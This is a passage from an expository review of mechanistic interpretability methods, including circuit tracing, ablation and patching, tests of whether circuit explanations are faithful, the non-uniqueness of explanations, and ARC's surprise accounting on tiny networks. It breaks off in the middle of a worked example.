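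Its graphs take little enough compute to compare across many prompts, and the comparison suggests that an explanation of one prompt may not generalise to others. In GPT-2 Small, swapping the order of the names at the start of the sentence changes the mechanism. If Mary comes second, the model marks her name as the second item in a pair and uses that mark to pick it. If she comes first, the model can't do this and relies on vaguer cues about repeated structure. The same head makes the final choice in both cases, but it uses different information. In Pythia-160M, changes of wording matter more than the order of the names.

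*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that traces an output through both attention and MLPs. Both can be written as a kind of lookup, φ(S)U, where S is a set of scores, φ turns the scores into weights, and U holds the values they weight. The scores belong to earlier tokens in attention and to neurons in an MLP. UNPACK starts with each component's contribution to the output's logit. It divides that contribution among the tokens or neurons whose values produced it, then divides each share among the earlier components that made the score high. It repeats this layer by layer until it has assigned the whole contribution to the words of the prompt.

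On 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John, UNPACK gave the most credit to the correct name 97 times in GPT-2 Small. That alone proves little, since the model is copying a name and the credit would naturally go to the place it copied from. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at the credit for the wrong answer, "John". Earlier research had found that the second "John" triggers the model to suppress that name. The first "John" received 22 percent of the positive credit and the second received 7 percent. In sentences without repetition, a name in the same place as the second "John" received 24 percent. The same pattern appeared in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

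The 97 percent figure is for the best of six versions, and the others scored between 1 and 64 percent. Chen and colleagues argue that the weakest versions lack information because they ignore two of the three inputs to each attention head. But they chose the best version using a task whose mechanism was already known, and they didn't test it on any other task. The number of paths also grows so fast with depth that components can get large scores just from having many paths. To find the relevant components, the user has to know which type of connection to look at. Because UNPACK follows what the model computed on one input, it can't show what would have happened if something had been different.

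UNPACK's paths run through numbered heads and layers, and it doesn't attach meanings to them. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire think the model's neurons could supply those meanings. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely, if one considers their role in a circuit as well as the text that activates them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known confusing neurons. These were in the last layers of an early image network, and ordinary improvements to its design made at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

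If this is right, error nodes for the MLPs would become unnecessary, since a layer's neurons account for its output exactly. But in 2025 Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features did much better than neurons on every measure they used. They set weakly active neurons to zero and judged the rest partly by automated descriptions of the text that activates them. Tigges and colleagues consider this kind of evidence insufficient.

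### Newer models and longer outputs

Much of the detailed published work is still about Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the study of attention heads by Luger and colleagues in May 2026. Some newer tools are easier to use but don't produce the full graph. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) improved it in October. The lens applies a single table of numbers, computed in advance by averaging over many texts, to each layer's activity. On the Dallas prompt, such a tool might reveal that "Texas" was present, but it would not trace how "Texas" arose or how it affected later steps.

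A graph explains one token, and a typical answer has hundreds. The cause of a token can also lie well before it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". When they traced that word, they found "rabbit" features already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Those features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. To explain the whole line, a researcher would need a graph for each word and a way to connect the graphs.

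Single outputs are much harder to trace in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A chain of 5,000 tokens would need 5,000 graphs, one for each token. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) works with the text instead. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the chain into units chosen by the user, leaves units out, and fits linear equations for how the probability of each later unit depends on the earlier ones. On four reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT's scores matched the models' behaviour more closely than those of other methods. The scores suggest that the first and last steps have special influence, and that models may refer back to the question in the middle and later stages.

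This kind of explanation is short and covers a whole answer, but its smallest parts are pieces of text. So it can show that step 12 depended on step 3, but not what the network did with step 3. It also misses any reasoning that the model doesn't write down, which may be more common in newer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

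## Experiments that test whether a trace is faithful and complete

A trace is a hypothesis about how a network produced an output. Researchers test it by changing something inside the network and comparing the result with what the trace predicts. They can switch off an internal part (ablation) or replace its activity with its activity on another input (patching). In most of these experiments, they judge completeness by behaviour on one task. If an explanation is complete, the parts it names should be able to do the task alone, and the rest of the network should fail without them.

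### Swapping one activation

Take two prompts that differ by one word:

- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The expected next word is "Mary" if John gives the drink and "John" if Mary does. To find out whether an attention head matters, a researcher can measure the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose the head outputs 6 on the "John gave" prompt, and the rest of the network halves this and adds 1, for a logit difference of 4. On the "Mary gave" prompt, the head outputs 2. The researcher then reruns the "John gave" prompt, changing only the head's output from 6 to 2. The logit difference falls to 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so the swap has removed half of the model's preference for "Mary".

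In a real model, a head outputs a vector and later layers respond to it in more complicated ways, so the researcher has to run the model to find the new difference. The result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose the head's average output over many similar prompts is 5:

| Replacement for the head's output | Value | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original run) | 6 | 4 | – |
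| Zero | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Average over similar prompts | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Output on the "Mary gave" prompt | 2 | 2 | 2 |

So the head accounts for three quarters, an eighth or half of the preference, depending on the method. All three figures are correct because they measure different things. Zero ablation removes everything the head does, including any constant amount it adds on every prompt. Mean ablation keeps that constant amount and removes only what is particular to this prompt. The swap isolates what differs between the two prompts.

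Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose mean ablation over zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, later parts of a model may rely on a head's usual output, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. The average depends on which prompts go into it. If every prompt repeats a name, the averaged activity still carries the information that some name occurs twice, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

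### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes the "John gave" sentence with "Mary". They generated similar sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3 percent of the time. But the right name had an average probability of only 49 percent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at about 80 percent, so presumably some other word is often the most likely one. The circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it writes a name at all.

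A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues found groups of attention heads that correspond to these steps. "Duplicate token" heads mark the second "John" as a repeat. "S-inhibition" heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, carry this information to the end of the sentence and make later heads attend less to "John". "Name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

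The researchers found these groups of heads by working backwards from the logits using path patching. Unlike ordinary patching, which changes everything downstream of a head, path patching overwrites the head's output only along chosen routes, so it can measure the head's direct effect on one later component. They used it to identify three name movers near the end of the model. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

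The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some of these heads lower the logit of the right name, which may limit the model's loss when it is wrong. The circuit doesn't explain what the MLPs do. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail.

When the researchers removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. They called eight of these heads "backup name movers" and added them to the circuit. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Backups make ablation an unreliable measure of a part's importance, because removing a part can have little effect even if it contributes most of the result in normal operation.

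### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then scored their own circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) that of the circuit when they replace everything outside it with averages. They used three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, or 13 percent of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.
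- Completeness: for every set K of parts in the circuit, the gap |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K makes a clear difference.

The minimality condition involves K because removing v alone may change nothing if a backup can replace it. The researchers therefore remove the backup first. All 26 heads met this condition, although some contributed as little as 1 percent of the original logit difference.

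Completeness is much harder to check, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads, the gap stayed small. They then searched for bad cases by building the set K one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most. This gave gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. The circuit imitates the intact model well, but the two behave very differently when certain sets of heads are removed from both, so something important is missing from the explanation.

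They also compared it with a smaller circuit that omits the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. The smaller circuit was just as faithful by their measure, with a gap of 0.1, but it failed the completeness test even when they removed random sets of heads. An explanation can therefore score high on faithfulness and still leave out parts that matter.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. If the model finds "Mary" by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The model then preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on the original sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence wasn't enough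 by itself to cause the mistake. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

Their circuit later became a standard benchmark for new methods, but an AI system that seems to discover it may only be recalling published work from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 that describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and refers to published work, though the answer wrongly credits the research to Anthropic.

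### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through the same statistical tests. Two came from networks that a compiler had built directly from short programs, one to reverse a sequence and one to calculate the proportion of a certain token. The correct circuits for these are known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained networks:

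- the indirect-object circuit
- a "greater-than" circuit, also in GPT-2 small, for sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the model should continue with a later year
- an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence
- a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a piece of computer code

Each of the three strict tests turns an ideal into a hypothesis that data can reject.

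**Equivalence.** The circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, so each should outscore the other on about half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed a range of 40 to 60 percent. This standard is demanding because a circuit that scores below the model on nine prompts out of ten fails, however small the gap.

The **independence** test compares the model's scores with the circuit removed to the whole model's scores on the same prompts. If the circuit does all of the computation for the task, the rest of the model should have no information about the task, so the two sets of scores should be statistically independent.

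**Minimality** requires every connection in the circuit to matter. To measure the effect of removing a useless connection, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the added connections and recorded the change, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times per circuit. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than most of these test removals.

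| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in: reverse | pass | pass | pass |
| Built-in: proportion | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The built-in circuits passed all three tests, which suggests that passing is possible. No discovered circuit passed all three, and the only two that passed any came from small toy models. A pass on equivalence or independence is weaker evidence than a fail, because it means only that the data did not reveal a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

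Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests, in which the discovered circuits did much better. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's connections. The two circuits clearly included connections that matter for their tasks, but they also included unnecessary ones. The researchers could remove about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about 50 percent in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

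The choice of replacement value again affected the result. When Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activity with activity from a similar prompt, removing the entire model did less damage on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks than removing only the circuit. This strange result disappeared when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. Ameisen and colleagues cite a related finding by Miller and colleagues that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the ablation method.

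### Perturbing attribution graphs

Unlike the circuits above, which consist of parts of the original model, an attribution graph consists of features from a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two models work. They test it by perturbing the same features in both and comparing the effects.

A perturbation usually reverses the sign of a feature's activation. Each feature in the researchers' cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so they change its contribution over a range of layers at once. Within that range, they hold the rest of each MLP's output at its original value. Otherwise a change at one layer would cause further changes at the next, and the feature's effect would be counted twice. After that range, the model runs normally except that its attention patterns stay frozen.

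One test used the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball". In the graph, one path starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts from the name and promotes basketball. If the paths run in parallel, suppressing either should reduce the logit of "basketball" but leave the other path mostly intact, and both predictions were correct.

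Two choices made these tests easier to pass. The researchers typically picked the range of layers that produced the largest effect, and they perturbed whole groups of features and checked mainly whether the effects went in the expected direction. The tests also froze attention, which prevents features from changing where heads attend. The graph omits these changes, so the tests can't reveal that they are missing.

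Ameisen and colleagues also took pairs of features and compared the first feature's influence on the second in the graph with the effect of ablating the first in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranks all the effects correctly. They then compared the replacement model as a whole with the original by perturbing both. One layer after the perturbation, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. From layer to layer, the replacement's changes gradually became less accurate in direction and could become wildly wrong in size.

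Larger transcoders reconstruct the model's activity more accurately, but they predicted the size of distant effects even less accurately. The researchers suspect that freezing the divisors, which keep the vectors at a steady scale in the real model, contributes to these errors. An attribution graph for a single output is therefore fairly reliable evidence of what happens a few layers after a feature, but much less reliable for effects many layers later.

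### The right output by the wrong mechanism

Perturbations can go wrong because a transcoder learns to match outputs, and there may be several ways to do this. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives an example small enough to inspect completely. The original network calculates the absolute value of each number in a list. It does so with two neurons per number:

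|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one particular list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. With 5 percent repetition, the transcoder developed an extra feature that responds to that list and produces the whole answer at once. The original network has no such mechanism and treats the repeated list like any other.

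The extra feature arises because training penalises a transcoder for having many features active. The faithful method needs three active features for this list, one for each 1, while the memorised answer needs only one. Suppose the extra feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs. On the repeated list, it correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If x₁ drops to 0.5, it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, while the original network gives 0.5, 1 and 1. A small perturbation can therefore reveal an error that comparing outputs on the repeated list can't.

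Olah's proposed remedy uses this fact by penalising, during training, differences between how the transcoder and the original respond to small changes in their inputs. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature but left slight distortions in others. Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models. If features are spread over many shared neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, some of a layer's response to small changes is a side effect of the sharing and not worth copying.

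An explanation can also show the wrong number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, used a toy network of logic operations whose true mechanism was known. Cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour. This error is possible in the Dallas example, where the graph had both a path through Texas and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The swap to California supports the Texas step in the original model, but the direct path could be real or the transcoder could have introduced it.

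### A replication on GPT-2

Researchers can also test the method on a mechanism they have already studied by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Earlier experiments had identified MLP neurons that together suppress years before the one in the prompt and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then tested the most influential features on about a hundred versions of the sentence with different years.

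Many features were relevant. Several promoted larger numbers and, in ordinary text, were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But the features matched the known neurons only loosely. One of the strongest promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it could favour 62 even when the prompt's year was 1790. Another contributed only when the prompt's year was 1711, more like an entry in a table than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones and, in ordinary text, was active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

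These differences may have arisen because Goodfire selected features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier research combined many, or because it measured each feature's effect in isolation, although features act together. The transcoder may also have divided the computation differently from the model. The replication shows that the method finds relevant features on its own, but we can't tell from it which of the two descriptions is closer to what GPT-2 does, because Goodfire did not repeat the earlier causal experiments.

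### How incompatible explanations pass the same test

When a model has backup circuits, two different explanations of its behaviour can both pass a test of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that produces the right output if either one works. Each circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own, so each is perfectly faithful. But ablating either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that both are irrelevant. The researcher would have to remove both at once to see that they matter, and the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the size of the network.

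Méloux and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logic operations in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". These methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so at most one of them describes what a given set of neurons is doing.

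One common strategy starts by finding a circuit that does the task on its own and then interprets its neurons. In one network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as logic operations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Another common strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons whose activity corresponds to its intermediate steps. Researchers then swap those neurons' activity between inputs and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With just two candidate algorithms, 159 ways of matching steps to neurons scored perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

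When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers examined only the sparser circuits.

However, XOR is an unusually weak test of an explanation. It has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a neuron's activity gives little evidence about which operation it performs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic operations at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added operations, up to about four. A language model does far more with each part, which might narrow the possibilities further. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones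 still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has shown that the problem goes away in large models, where an exhaustive search is impossible.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The algorithm-first strategy has a more basic weakness. In a large network, a step of an algorithm seldom corresponds to particular neurons, so researchers learn an alignment map that translates a layer's activity into new variables. They swap one of those variables between two inputs, then use the map to translate the result back. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

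Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this score is meaningless if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under five assumptions, some map will match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that solves the task. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
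3. At every layer, some activity would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

The result holds because a powerful enough map can identify the input from the layer's activity, calculate the answer the algorithm would give, and choose new activity that makes the network output it. The network therefore doesn't need to share any steps with the algorithm.

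The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. Their experiments show that training can find maps nearly as permissive. For the indirect-object task, they tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a non-linear map, they matched it to untrained language models with random weights at 100 percent accuracy. They also matched it to small trained models that can't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task. On another task, however, one algorithm stayed near 50 percent accuracy with every map they tried, which they attribute to the maps not being powerful enough.

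Linear maps gave more plausible results. In a model with 410 million parameters, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training began.

### Stricter tests, simpler maps and practical use

Researchers can respond by allowing only linear maps. An untrained network then no longer passes, and a high score becomes evidence. But this assumes that networks represent the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are not represented that way. A linear map would miss a mechanism that uses such concepts. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Researchers can still report scores for maps of several complexities and repeat the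 test on a network with random weights. If a map scores equally well on the random network, its score reflects the map rather than the trained network.

Stricter tests can rule out some explanations that pass the current ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. They base this on the theory of causal abstraction, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that the theory also needs some limit on the maps. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in the XOR experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different mechanism because it involves one extra neuron. Vilas and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, so that an explanation has to pass tests with different weaknesses.

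The ambiguity comes from shortening the account. The full list of operations in a forward pass is unique, since the computer performed those operations and no others. Many shorter accounts are compatible with that list, and a test on one task rules out only some of them. These results therefore undermine the claim that a short account must be the right one because it passed a test, but they don't show that a complete account is impossible.

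Other researchers question whether there has to be a single right explanation. On this view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over patching. Makelov and colleagues warned that it can activate pathways that are normally dormant, and so give a false picture of how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied in part that people can still use the resulting explanations to predict and control behaviour. Physics has a similar case, in which the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

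Rival explanations of a network don't usually have that guarantee. Olah's transcoder agreed with the original on the repeated list but would give different answers on inputs near it. Two explanations may be equally useful for ordinary sentences but disagree about a passage in which both names occur twice. Which is good enough depends on whether anyone needs to predict what the model does with such passages, and unusual inputs are often the important ones for safety.

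## Attempts to understand very small networks completely

Some researchers avoid part of this ambiguity by studying networks so small that they can check an explanation against every weight, and sometimes every possible input. In this work, a full explanation has to cover everything the network does on its task, not just a single output. Under the strictest definition, it must also be possible to deduce the network's accuracy from the explanation.

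### Addition on a circle

The best-known early case is a network that does clock arithmetic. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do the same on a clock with 113 hours, adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got those right, but it failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

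The trained network does not add in any way taught at school. According to Nanda and colleagues, it follows these steps:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113.
2. It combines the two numbers into one angle, using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 when c is the right answer.
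4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies.

The network in their main experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough, because with frequency 14 alone the right answer scores 1 and an answer eight away scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer eight away scores about 1.4, because all five waves peak together only at the right answer.

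Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with formulas. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons with the polynomials raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by 3 percent and didn't change accuracy. When they deleted everything from the logits except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 percent. Deleting the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the output made the network worse than random guessing.

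This is much stronger evidence than there is for most circuits. But the formulas outperform the network, so they don't describe it exactly. They leave out something else the network does that slightly hurts its performance. They account for 95 percent of the variation in the logits, and they exclude 79 neurons that did not fit well enough. The polynomials describe what the neurons compute, but they were fitted to the neurons' activity rather than derived from the weights.

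Other networks solve the same problem differently. *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong and colleagues (2023), named the method above the "clock" algorithm and described an alternative, the "pizza" algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls the pizza algorithm unfamiliar but interpretable, and notes that both algorithms start by arranging the numbers in a circle. A single network can also run several algorithms in parallel, according to the summary in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024). So even for a task this simple, researchers can't assume that an explanation of one trained network applies to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm for the task. If that is right, whether two networks work the same way depends on how detailed the description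 is.

### Counting surprise

To say whether such an explanation is complete, researchers need a measure that penalises both gaps and excessive length. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, proposed one called surprise accounting. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

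Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The first term counts how many things in the explanation could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, 256 TRUEs are as surprising as 256 heads in a row, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

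The circuit has two halves that meet at the OR gate. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the NOT gates match up in a similar way. By a standard rule of logic, the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. This explanation takes 23 yes-or-no observations and leaves nothing surprising, for a total of 23 bits.

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The explanation can therefore be longer for a network that needed a lot of optimisation to perform well than for one that was nearly right from the start. This standard gives one answer to Lillicrap and Kording's worry about networks that store huge numbers of facts. If no explanation has a lower total surprise than a table of those facts, the table is a good enough explanation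 by this standard.

The count isn't fully objective. Noticing the OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND was the only alternative, and with four possible kinds of gate it would count as 2. The amount of optimisation is also hard to measure, though it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026, ARC published a collection of small trained networks as test cases. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of algorithmic task. ARC has spent most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each:

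h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

logits = W_oh hₙ

Here xₜ is the network's input at step t, a single number, and h is the list of the hidden neurons' values. W_hi is the table of weights from the input to the neurons, W_hh from the neurons to one another, and W_oh from the neurons to the output. After n numbers, the network outputs one logit for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest logit. With d neurons, it has d + d² + nd parameters.

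For two numbers and two neurons, that makes 10 parameters, and the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. After a rescaling that doesn't affect the output, the two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀) once the network has read the first number. Call these P and Q. After the second number, they become

P′ = ReLU(x₁ − p₁P + p₂Q)

Q′ = ReLU(−x₁ + q₁P − q₂Q)

In the trained network, p₁ and q₂ are at most 1, while p₂ and q₁ are at least 1. If all four were exactly 1, the formulas would simplify to P′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and Q′ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁), because P − Q is always x₀. The neurons would then show directly which number is larger. ARC built this version by hand, and it never makes a mistake.

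The trained network is less tidy but nearly as accurate. Let Δ be the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first, so Δ should be positive whenever x₀ is larger. It has the form Δ = −A·P′ + B·Q′, with A and B positive. Suppose that p₁ = 0.8, q₁ = 1.1, A = 1 and B = 2, and that the first number is 10:

| Second number x₁ | Active neurons | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Q′ | 2 × (11 − x₁) |
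| 8 to 11 | P′ and Q′ | 3 × (10 − x₁) |
| Above 11 | P′ | −(x₁ − 8) |

In the first and last rows, the numbers are far enough apart that Δ has the right sign even though the formula is lopsided. In the middle row, the lopsidedness of the two neurons cancels, so Δ changes sign at exactly 10. These weights are invented for illustration, but the real network has the same structure. It has three such pieces when x₀ is positive and three when x₀ is negative, and on each piece Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁.

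In the two middle pieces, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and ARC found that they are, to within about 1 part in 2,048. The boundary where the network changes its answer is therefore a line very close to x₀ = x₁. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that lies between the two lines. The gap on each side of the origin is about half of 1/2,048 of a radian, so the two gaps add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian. Dividing by the 2π radians in a full circle gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This calculation took a handful of operations, while estimating the rate as precisely by running the network would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

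ARC's count of the surprise in this explanation has three parts:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1.
- 4 bits for checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four outer pieces.
- 22 bits for finding a₀ and a₁ equal to 1 part in 2¹¹ in both middle pieces, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the error-rate calculation is nearly exact. The 4 bits in the second part seem to follow from the size checks in the first, so a stricter count might give 36. ARC argues that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied, since training probably had to push the coefficients in the middle pieces close together. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this network fully understood.

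### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Even at this size, checking every piece separately would make the explanation too long, so ARC looked for approximate symmetries that let one calculation cover several pieces. This produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which need different amounts of computation but are both roughly as efficient as running the network on random samples. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands this network, and it used the analysis to build a better version by hand, with 99.99 percent accuracy.

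The network with 16 neurons and ten numbers has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3 percent. A piece-by-piece check is hopeless because each neuron can be on or off at each step, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations (about 10⁴⁸). Many of these can't occur, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, the weights take up fewer than 14,000 bits, so an explanation that examined every piece would be enormously longer than the network and would not count as understanding under surprise accounting.

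ARC therefore tried to work out what individual neurons do. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons, and their weights are close to simple whole numbers. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the old values of neurons 2 and 4. Neuron 4 becomes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. On the list 3, 5, 2, this gives:

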